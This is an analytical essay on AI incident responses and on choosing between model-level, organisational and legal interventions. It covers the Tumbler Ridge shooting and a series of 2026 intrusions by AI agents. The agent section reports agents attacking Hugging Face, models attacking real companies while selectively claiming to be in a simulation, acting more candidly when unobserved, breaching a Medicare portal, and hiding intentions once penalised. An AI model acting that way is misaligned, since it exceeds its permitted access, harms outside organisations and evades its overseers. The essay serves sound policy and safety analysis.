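Design changes followed 112 incidents (10.57 percent), and AI companies initiated the changes in 109 of them. Usually only the company that controls a system can redesign it, so this doesn't show that companies acted without outside pressure. The design-change category includes both retraining a model and adding safeguards around it, so it covers both the model level and the organisation level. The "change of law or policy" category is similarly mixed, as it includes both South Korea's ban on possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes and a video company's decision to limit some content to verified business customers.

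Companies changed designs about twice as often as governments changed laws or policies. This is weak evidence of which response did more good, because one law can apply to every later incident of its kind, while a redesign usually affects one product. Laws also take longer, and some may have passed after Xiao and colleagues collected their data in late 2024.

The smaller counts are uncertain too. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human coders 87 percent of the time on whether a response had occurred. If it wrongly found a design change in 5 percent of the incidents that had none, about 50 of the 112 design changes it found would be false. Many real design changes are probably missing from the count, because companies make most repairs out of public view, and these could offset the false ones.

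A much larger study has the same limitation. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to classify the responses in 6,893 entries from all three databases. Courts, police or regulators acted in 33.5 to 44.6 percent of the entries, depending on the database, and someone restricted the system or its use in 19.5 to 25.2 percent. These shares exclude entries with no reported response, and some of the responses counted were only promises. The data also come from just one news article per entry, and Popchanovska and colleagues warn that the press rarely reports retraining and other internal repairs but usually reports court orders and settlements.

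Pi and colleagues followed 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. They coded every outcome of each case, so some cases count more than once below. Sixteen cases led to a system or project being abandoned, 15 to structural changes such as a new law or a different company policy, and only 5 to a technical repair. Six brought compensation, 5 restored what people had lost, and 6 produced only symbolic change or none. Sixteen were at least partly unresolved.

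Pi and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample, so their cases give limited support to the argument for intervening in institutions, even though abandonment and structural change were each about three times as common as technical repair. One of their main sources was a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, which helps explain why 37 percent of their cases ended in abandonment, while Xiao and colleagues found a discontinued product or feature after only 4.4 percent of incidents.

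The case histories are more useful than the totals because they show how much official and practical outcomes can differ. In 2012, people in Idaho challenged a formula that set their budgets for disability care under Medicaid, the public health programme. The state called the formula a trade secret. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula and improve appeals, but in 2025 a court held its health department in contempt over the delays, and the work was still unfinished in 2026. By contrast, in August 2020 Britain took only days to withdraw an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level (school-leaving) grades. Teachers' assessments were already available to replace it.

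### Data that would show whether harm fell

None of these studies measured whether a response reduced harm. Popchanovska and colleagues suggest linking each response to what happened next, including whether similar incidents recurred, how long the harm lasted and how quickly people recovered. Comparing the number of reported incidents before and after a change is not enough, because that number depends on how willing people are to report as well as on how much harm occurs. If a new law cut harmful events from 1,000 to 600 a year but raised the share that people report from 2 to 5 percent, the law would appear to have failed because reports would rise from 20 to 30.

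To estimate an intervention's effect, researchers would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on publicity, such as police records or regular surveys of pupils. They would also need data on how much people use the system, to calculate a rate, and a comparison group that didn't get the intervention. In a hypothetical example, a state requires a trained reviewer to confirm every gun-detector alert before a school calls the police. Needless police visits there fall from 12 to 5 per 1,000 alerts, while in a neighbouring state with the same detector they fall from 12 to 10. The best estimate of the rule's effect is (5 − 12) − (10 − 12), or five fewer visits per 1,000 alerts. If the vendor had also retrained the detector in the first state alone, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the rule from that of the retraining.

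To test a change to a model, a developer could give the new version to a random half of its users, change nothing else, and measure both the effects on users and the scores of the answers. To test a change to an organisation, school districts could adopt a new alert procedure in random order. To compare the two levels directly, researchers could assign some schools a better detector, some a better procedure, some both and some neither.

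Laws are harder to test. Frontier developers sell the same models across the United States, so a law in California may change what people in Texas use, which leaves no clean comparison group. Laws about deployers, such as schools and employers, are easier to evaluate because their effects mostly stay within the state.

All of this requires records that the databases mostly lack, such as which version of a model was running and which safeguards were on. Jiao and colleagues propose compulsory reports with standard details, including the child's age band, the setting, and whether the child had used the system or only appeared in its output. They point out that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so regulators could add these details to that requirement.

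Even good records won't show where to intervene against catastrophes, which are too rare to count. Researchers would have to count hazards instead, such as agents escaping from test environments, and then show that having fewer of them makes a catastrophe less likely.

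## Two cases examined at all three levels

Incident databases reduce each case to a few codes. Court filings, government documents and companies' own accounts give a much fuller picture of two cases from 2026. The first is a mass shooting in Canada, eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker from ChatGPT. The second is a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

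### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's automated review had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. One lawsuit gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Employees considered alerting the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by CKOM. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. It later said it had considered a referral but decided the activity did not meet its threshold (SeekYourSounds, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*). Van Rootselaar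 opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

Much less is known about what the model did. The police have redacted their descriptions of the two accounts in court documents, CFJC Today reports. In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). The victims' lawsuits also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. If these allegations are true, the model failed as well as the company.

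The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints also allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators and that Altman approved the decision.

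OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond's employer, the broadcaster NPR, that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police, but the apology doesn't settle who made the decision or why.

The answer affects the remedy. If trained investigators applied a threshold that was too high, OpenAI could lower it. If executives overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, they could do so again under a lower threshold, so a better remedy would be to let investigators contact the police without executives' approval.

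OpenAI was also slow to tell officials what it knew. At a prearranged meeting with the provincial government the day after the shooting, it did not mention its earlier concerns, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The next day it asked the province for a contact at the RCMP.

### Canadian law and Bill C-34

No Canadian law required OpenAI to report the account. Internet services must by law report child sexual abuse material, but Parliament had not created a similar duty for threats of violence. No Canadian regulator had the power to examine OpenAI's decision either, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* points out.

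The company changed its rules first. By 26 February, OpenAI had said that under its new, lower threshold it would have sent Van Rootselaar's messages to the police. It also promised to set up points of contact with Canadian police forces, The Logic reports. But a company can always write a rule that would have caught a case it already knows about. Judging the new threshold also requires knowing how many harmless people OpenAI now refers to the police. The company could also raise the threshold again without anyone else's approval.

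On 10 June, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 has received most of the publicity, but the bill also creates duties for chatbot companies. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone else, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. Companies must also reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence, and publish safety plans with their policies and statistics. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the bill requires companies to publish this information instead of requiring them to report incidents.

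So if the bill as introduced had been law in June 2025, OpenAI would still not have had to call the police. It would have had to offer Van Rootselaar a conversation with a crisis worker if she expressed an intention to kill. A new Digital Safety Commission could also have questioned OpenAI's safety plan and imposed penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

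The bill is still some way from becoming law. On 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. If the bill passes, the Commission will still have to be set up. According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), an opposition member told the House that the government's own estimate for appointing the Commission and writing its rules was 12 to 18 months or more.

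British Columbia's attorney general wants to go further and has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the part AI played (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

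### The privacy argument against compulsory reporting

The duty to report that seems obvious after a massacre would require companies to examine everyone's conversations, because they can't find the next dangerous user otherwise. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in March that applying online harms law to chatbots would bring monitoring into private exchanges that earlier proposals had deliberately protected. The government had relied on those protections to argue that its previous bill respected the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In 2021, it was widely criticised for suggesting that platforms monitor users proactively and report to the police within tight deadlines.

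People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they believe a remark could lead to a police visit, some will stop talking, possibly including people a crisis worker could have helped.

Planned attacks are also so rare that most reports would concern harmless people. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and five of them are planning an attack. A review process that catches four of the five, and wrongly flags one in 20,000 of the others, would send the police about 504 names, fewer than 1 percent of which would belong to real attackers. A stricter process might catch two of the five and wrongly flag one person in a million. The police would then get a manageable 12 names, but no warning about the other three attackers. These figures are invented, but any threshold involves a similar trade-off.

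A mistaken report can do serious harm, as when a false alarm at Kenwood High School led police to handcuff a boy over a bag of crisps. OpenAI's reason for not reporting was that "over-enforcement" could hurt young people, for example if officers turned up unannounced, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Companies might report too much if they faced large fines for missing an attacker and none for reporting an innocent person. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill already creates this incentive, because its duties are unclear and its penalties high.

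The Centre adds that a police report is a last resort, useful only once harm is close. It would rather start with risk assessments and safer design.

I find these arguments convincing against a duty to search all conversations and report anything suspicious. They are weaker against a duty to report a threat that a company's staff have already read and judged credible. By then the company has intruded on the user's privacy, and the remaining question is whether the danger justifies telling the police. OpenAI also refers users to the police voluntarily, so a privacy objection to compulsory reports also applies to its present practice. A statute could protect users better than that practice by setting a public threshold for reporting and limiting what a company may send.

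Even if the duty were narrow and applied only after staff had judged a threat credible, a company could avoid it by having staff read fewer conversations. Legislators would then have to require some level of review, which would bring back much of the original objection.

### What might have prevented the shooting

The most plausible answer is a referral to the police in June 2025, a decision that rested with the organisation. It would have given the police eight months to assess Van Rootselaar. It is unknown whether they would have found grounds to act, and the inquest may show how much they could have done.

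A law requiring referral would have helped only if its threshold had been lower than the one OpenAI applied. In April 2026, the company described its policy as notifying the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If Parliament had written those words into a statute, OpenAI could have reached the same decision and said it was complying.

Banning the account achieved little, because Van Rootselaar could open another. OpenAI might have kept her out by checking users' identities, but that would have reduced everyone's privacy. Training a model not to help plan violence has the advantage of affecting every account, so OpenAI doesn't need to recognise a returning user. If the coaching allegations are true, better training might have denied her some help, though it would not have removed her wish to kill.

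### AI agents inside other organisations' systems

In the agent incidents, by contrast, the models themselves clearly behaved badly. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents of misconduct by AI agents, most from 2026. The largest intrusion, in July, led OpenAI to pause some training. About 1,200 of its agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them, with no human directing them, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI team had noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but OpenAI did not respond adequately to the warning.

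Four other incidents involved Anthropic's Claude models. An outside partner had built exercises in which the models were supposed to break into simulated targets. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the partner's set-up left a connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's products, and each worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

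In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but treated the ability to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company.

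Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In its first report, on 30 July, it blamed the test set-up more than the models, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models' reasoning about being in a simulation was biased, because they had interpreted the evidence selectively to justify continuing, and that they had persisted despite likely harm. In follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

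The two faults made each other worse. A false statement in the prompt gave the models a reason to treat real companies as imaginary, and the models then discounted evidence that the statement was wrong. When Anthropic recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 percent of runs. Newer models did much better, but still acted harmfully in about 30 percent.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Some of the prompts were faulty, but agents given correct instructions also misbehaved. In one run, an agent used fake identities to try to get harmful code into a real project, but a volunteer maintainer rejected it.

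### OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament.

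| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
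| 19 September | News has reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which partly explains why discovery took 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but the agency that could repair the portal did not, and the review doesn't explain that delay. OpenAI then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message sat for about a day and a half. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

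Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and complained to Altman about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The direct damage appears to have been small, but until the agency knew about the weakness, it could not stop anyone else from using it.

### Disclosure rules and later changes

Australia had no dedicated AI safety law at the time. California's SB 53, which requires some incidents to be reported within 15 days, may not have covered the breach either. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest that nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, but they say this reading needs separate legal analysis. Breaking into a statistics portal without hurting anyone would probably not meet that definition. It is also unclear how the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act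 applies to these incidents.

If SB 53 had applied, the report would have gone to Californian officials. Counted from 12 August, the 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia. But the report would have helped get the portal repaired only if someone had passed it on.

Since the breaches, OpenAI has required staff who respond to alerts to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. It now rewards models in training for stopping safely when they can't complete a task by permitted means. It has been notifying dozens of outside organisations, and says reviewing its agents' logs will take months. The Australian government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

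### How *Deviant Machines* explains the intrusions

Lemieux and Abouzeid, of Georgetown University, borrow their explanation from criminology. They call the agents "deviant", meaning that the agents departed from somebody's rules, rather than "criminal", which would imply intent.

One of the theories they use comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people "innovate" when society presses them towards a goal but blocks the legitimate ways to reach it. Several agents fit this pattern, in that they had a task, found the permitted route closed and looked for another. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' messages were mostly about 198 test problems that no model had solved. The remedy would be to set tasks that agents can complete, or reward them for reporting that they can't.

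A second theory, *routine activity theory*, holds that crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and nobody present can prevent it. Its later versions distinguish three roles, and Lemieux and Abouzeid find a failure in each.

| Role | Example from the incidents | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler, who controls the offender | OpenAI | It did not monitor the agents' reasoning during the Hugging Face attack |
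| Place manager, who controls the setting | Anthropic's testing partner | It left an internet connection open |
| Guardian, who protects the target | Hugging Face | Its security system detected signs of the attack but did not alert the staff on call |

This theory suits AI agents because it doesn't depend on the offender's motives. It also directs attention to people outside the developer, such as the volunteer who was an effective guardian in refusing the harmful code.

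Lemieux and Abouzeid assign the agent no responsibility for prevention because it controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct. Any measure aimed at a model is therefore someone else's duty, usually the developer's.

They also warn against simply punishing bad behaviour in training. In earlier experiments, researchers penalised models for stating bad intentions in their written reasoning. The models learned to hide the intentions and continued to misbehave. A developer who responded to these incidents in the same way could end up with agents that are harder to monitor.

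The study has important limits, most of which Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge. They chose incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, and included no comparable cases in which agents behaved well, so they can't estimate how common misbehaviour is or show what caused it. Technical explanations, such as faulty rewards or unclear permissions, fit much of the same evidence. Merton's theory fits only partly, because some agents in the British tests misbehaved even when their instructions were correct. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the normalisation of deviance only as a hypothesis, since one episode per company can't show that managers repeatedly accepted warning signs. Their list of incidents includes attempts on the Australian health agency but not the Medicare breach itself.

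### What might have prevented the intrusions

The surest way to prevent Anthropic's four incidents would have been to disconnect the test from the internet. That would have protected outside companies however badly the models behaved, and someone could have checked the connection before each run. Better training would have reduced the danger but, judging by Anthropic's figures, would not have removed it.

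The same remedy doesn't work for the Medicare breach, because an agent that researches public spending needs to go online. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have, and applying them seems the most plausible way to have prevented the breach. OpenAI reports that misbehaviour fell by a factor of 100 when it ran agents with its product safeguards. But OpenAI changed several things at once in that comparison, which came from the Hugging Face investigation, so the safeguards might have had a smaller effect in the Medicare case. Training the agent to stop when it couldn't get the data might also have worked. Services Australia could have fixed the weakness in its portal if it had known about it.

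A disclosure law would not have prevented any of the break-ins, but it could have shortened the period in which the portal remained exposed.

### Detection and disclosure in the two cases

At Tumbler Ridge, the automated system flagged the right account and people then decided what to do, so a more accurate classifier would have changed nothing. The agent incidents involved several failures rather than a single decision of that kind. The models acted recklessly, the tests lacked basic protections, and in the Medicare case the company told the victim late. Fixing any one of these problems would have left the others in place.

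In both cases, a company knew about a danger before the public authorities did, but the arguments for compulsory disclosure differ. A report about a ChatGPT user exposes a person's private conversations and may send armed police to an innocent teenager's home. A report about an agent's break-in mainly describes the company's own software, so the privacy argument, which is strong in the first case, has little force here. The report also goes to an organisation that needs the information to protect itself, and if it is mistaken, that organisation spends some hours checking its systems.

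A duty to notify victims should also specify whom to contact. Information about the Medicare breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, so a company could meet a strict deadline and still leave the people in charge uninformed.

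## How to choose and combine levels

At Tumbler Ridge, the best chance to intervene was probably a call to the police. In Anthropic's security tests, the best chance was to disconnect the internet. Neither remedy would have helped in the other case, so comparing particular interventions by the same criteria works better than always favouring one level.

### Eight criteria

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
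| Causal effect | If the change worked perfectly, how much of the harm would stop? |
| Knowledge | Do the people making the change know enough to get it right? |
| Power to act | Can they make it happen, or only ask someone else to? |
| Speed | Will it take effect before the harm is serious or irreversible? |
| Reach | How many of the systems that could cause this harm does it cover? |
| Cost to legitimate use | What do honest users lose? |
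| Ease of evasion | How cheaply can someone get round it? |
| Legitimacy | Are these people entitled to decide for those affected? |

These criteria partly overlap with the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, which deals with who should pay, and with Shavell's conditions for choosing between liability and regulation. Unlike those ideas, they also apply to choices inside a company, such as whether to retrain a model or add a filter.

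To judge causal effect, it helps to start with the harm and work back to everything that contributes to it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends. The essay cites the response to Hurricane Katrina as a warning. After a levee broke, the response was a $14.5 billion flood control system, although run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. People who start with the AI model can make the same mistake by improving only the component they were already looking at.

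Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, explain that prevention is most valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too fast to remedy, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Waiting until harm occurs lets lawmakers learn from what actually goes wrong, but it leaves victims to suffer the harm and then seek compensation through slow and expensive legal processes.

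Legitimacy is an easy criterion to overlook. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses a checklist from the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who judge a body by its independence, representativeness, expertise and capacity to do the work. AI developers usually have the expertise and capacity, but they are not independent and they represent few people besides their investors and customers. Other organisations can supply what developers lack. For example, StopNCII, a non-profit that works with victims of sexual images made without consent, keeps a database that helps companies identify known images. The essay suggests that the people who compile training datasets should use the database to remove such images, because cleaning one dataset improves every model trained on it.

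### Why the criteria conflict

An intervention that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. The developer knows the most about its model but profits from judging it leniently. It can tighten a filter in an afternoon without anyone else's approval, whereas a legislature may need years to reach a decision, though voters can hold it accountable for the result.

Interventions with wider reach tend to interfere more with legitimate use. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that interventions become blunter the further they are from the end user. A change to a model affects every hospital, school and laboratory that uses it, including those with good reason to want what the developer removed. They also point out that encouraging open-weight models would keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, but would make it harder to enforce rules and to limit what attackers can do.

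A rule can also cover less of the risk once people adapt to it. Paz argues that companies reorganise how they make decisions to stay below regulatory thresholds, and that the risk then moves to actors regulators can't easily see. The argument is theoretical, but it is a reason to ask where a harmful activity would go next.

Adding up scores on the eight criteria would be a mistake, because two of them, causal effect and power to act, are conditions that every intervention has to meet. A warning on the download page of an open-weight model is quick, cheap and easy to justify, but it does nothing to stop an attacker, and high scores on other criteria should not make up for that. Likewise, a remedy that nobody can carry out prevents nothing. The other six criteria are matters of degree, and people will weigh them differently.

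### The hierarchy of controls

*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, ranks five kinds of workplace safety measures from most to least preferred, from removing a hazard to relying on people to protect themselves. Here is how they might apply to false alarms from a school's gun detector.

| Control | Workplace example | Gun detector |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Don't use a detector |
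| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Buy a detector that raises fewer false alarms |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier between workers and the hazard | Have the software withhold alerts from the principal until a reviewer confirms them |
| Administrative controls | Train staff and limit access | Train principals to check for cancellations |
| Personal protective equipment | Provide respirators | Teach pupils what to do if armed police stop them |

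The CDC says the top three controls work better because they depend little on what people do at the time. Kenwood is consistent with this, since the system there relied on a principal noticing a message. The CDC adds that elimination and substitution are often simplest and cheapest at the design stage and hard to fit into an existing process, which is also true of filtering training data.

The ranking doesn't place any one level above the others. In the table, elimination is a decision by the school district, and substitution may involve a different model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures for frontier AI into data, model, system and ecosystem, but the order of these categories doesn't match the ranking. For example, a company that decides not to release a model has eliminated a hazard that better data might only have reduced.

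The hierarchy fits AI badly in other ways. A factory can often replace a toxic solvent and still make the same product, but the knowledge that makes a model dangerous in biology may also make it useful to a vaccine researcher. Removing the gun detector would end its false alarms, but also any chance that it would detect a gunman. For frontier AI, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) accepts that developers may be unable to eliminate some hazards and will have to reduce them instead. It gives the example of work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reported that a training method cut the risk of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent.

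Attackers also try to get around controls, which workplace hazards such as solvents do not. CDC says the best engineering controls prevent users from interfering with them, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can interfere with its safeguards by retraining it. A measure near the top of the hierarchy of controls may therefore fail against an attacker even if it works well against accidents.

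### Regulating plans, actions or results

A legislature that has decided to regulate companies still has to choose what to require of them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work that they control.

| What the rule covers | Example for a chatbot used by teenagers | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify the dangers to teenagers, write a plan to reduce them and keep records | Results are hard to measure, and companies differ or change quickly |
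| Actions | Show a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide | Companies work in similar ways with stable technology |
| Results | Keep dangerous answers below 1 in 10,000 on the regulator's test | The regulator can measure results accurately and cheaply |

Rules that require planning became common in food safety. Inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes, and meat plants differed too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of production, set their own limits at the points where they could control those hazards, and record whether they had kept to the limits.

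Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is a similar case because it has so many uses, and changes so fast, that a regulator can't write one design standard or test for all of it. They make exceptions for narrow tools and well-understood dangers. A car's AI-assisted brakes can take the same test as any other brakes, and a law could specify how a chatbot must respond to a request for help with self-harm. They also cite studies that found less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses after governments introduced planning rules. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly follow this approach, requiring large developers to write and follow their own frameworks.

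The main weakness of requiring companies to write plans is that a company may write a good one and not carry it out if doing so is expensive. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that required companies to make a plan but didn't require them to follow it. They also concede that "good management" is ambiguous, which makes a plan hard to judge.

Three features of AI make the choice harder than it was for meat plants. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a company can work out how to prevent a harm more easily than the government can, but a frontier developer may not understand its own model well enough to plan. Regulators can test meat for bacteria, but they can't wait for catastrophes to happen before judging whether a developer's precautions work. And once a developer has published a model's weights, the people running it may have no company, plan or records.

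### Substitutes and dependent measures

Two measures are *substitutes* if either could prevent the harm without the other. In Anthropic's tests, cutting the internet connection and training the models never to attack real companies would have been substitutes. Other measures depend on each other. For example, a regulator needs tests to judge a model, and the test results have no effect unless someone is required to act on them.

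If two measures each work 80 percent of the time and fail independently, the pair prevents harm 96 percent of the time when they are substitutes, because either one is enough. When the measures depend on each other, both must work, so the pair prevents harm only 64 percent of the time.

How well each level already works affects where to spend the next dollar. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of dangerous models, and developers withhold 30 percent of the models that fail it. This stops 27 percent of dangerous models. A perfect test would raise that to 30 percent, while a law that made developers withhold 80 percent of the models that fail the existing test would raise it to 72 percent. If the law already existed and the test detected only 10 percent of dangerous models, better testing would be the priority.

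*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, recommends several measures that depend on each other. Outside evaluators need legal protection before they can safely test a company's claims. Reports of harm after release are most useful if they reach an agency that can act on them. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing agencies could often do so, and that reviewing their powers would show where no agency can.

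### An example of layered safeguards

Engineers often layer safeguards that can substitute for one another, an approach called *defence in depth*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) organises technical research this way, from assessing risks and building trustworthy systems to controlling them after release and helping society withstand harms that the other layers fail to prevent.

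A company might run a chatbot with three barriers against a dangerous request. The model fails to refuse with probability 0.1, an output filter misses the answer with probability 0.2, and staff monitoring misses it with probability 0.3. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that harm gets through is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6 percent.

Now add a 10 percent chance that the company has rushed the release, so that the model is badly trained, the filter is untested and the staff are unprepared. Assume that this defeats all three barriers. If c is the chance of the common cause and q is the chance that all three barriers fail independently, the chance of harm is

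c + (1 − c)q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006 = 10.54 percent.

The company can afford to halve either the model's failure rate or the chance of a rushed release. The first option reduces the chance of harm to 10.27 percent, and the second reduces it to 5.57 percent. The second reduction is about 18 times as large, so the second option would be better value even at ten times the price.

Working on the model is the better choice when q is greater than c, assuming both options cost the same. Suppose the company publishes the model's weights. Users can then delete the filter, and staff can't see the conversations, so those barriers always fail. Suppose also that attackers get past the model's refusals half the time, so q is 50 percent.

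| Change | Company runs the model | Company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.54% | 55.0% |
| Halve the model's failure rate | 10.27% | 32.5% |
| Halve the chance of a rushed release | 5.57% | 52.5% |

A company could also reduce the chance of harm by moving a barrier to where the common cause doesn't affect it. In the version where the company runs the model, suppose an outside body takes over the monitoring and still misses 30 percent of dangerous answers, even when the company rushes a release. A rushed release then defeats only two barriers, and the chance of harm falls to 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3.54 percent. This is a lower chance of harm than halving the number of rushed releases would give, even though no barrier has improved. Combining levels is useful because barriers that belong to different organisations are less likely to fail for the same reason.

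All these figures are invented, and c is the hardest to estimate in practice. A company can measure how often its filter fails, but it has few rushed releases to study and little desire to publicise them. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small failure rates gives a false sense of control, especially when the rates come from whoever made the component. They also reject the older "Swiss cheese" picture of safety, in which harm gets through when holes in several layers happen to line up, because it treats failures as random.

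The calculation also covers only one attempt. An attacker who makes 500 independent attempts, each with a 0.6 percent chance of success, has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Against someone that persistent, closing the account after the first few attempts may reduce the risk more than improving any of the three barriers.

### Biased benefit decisions

Suppose a government agency uses a model to decide who gets a disability benefit, and people from one ethnic group complain that it treats them unfairly. Legitimacy matters most here, because someone has to choose what "fair" means before an engineer can fix the model.

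Imagine 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with 500 eligible in group A and 200 in group B. The model approves 90 percent of eligible applicants and 10 percent of ineligible ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal.

| | Eligible and approved | Ineligible but approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Group B | 180 | 80 | 31% |

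An approval is three times as likely to be wrong in group B. If officials respond by checking group B's approvals more often, eligible people in that group will face more suspicion. The developer could make approvals equally reliable, but only by giving the groups different error rates. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research identifying at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. Choosing among them is a political decision, so a legislature, or an agency accountable to one, should make it.

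The results are fairly easy to measure because trained staff could decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the model's answers, though the staff may have biases of their own. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, this favours a rule about results. A rule about actions, such as a ban on using race as an input, would be easy to enforce but would achieve little. Coglianese and Crum explain that a model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and that a ban may keep developers from discovering this.

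Once the legislature has set the standard, changing the model may be the most effective fix, as with the health-risk algorithm. The agency should also be able to suspend the model without waiting for a court, since Idaho's dispute over disability budgets was still unresolved nine years after the settlement. Someone who loses a benefit may be evicted long before a retrained model is ready, and back payments won't undo the eviction.

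### Weapons knowledge in an open-weight model

For this harm, speed and ease of evasion matter most. Nobody can recall published weights, so the best time to act is before release, by filtering the training data and withholding the model if an attacker could undo the filtering too easily.

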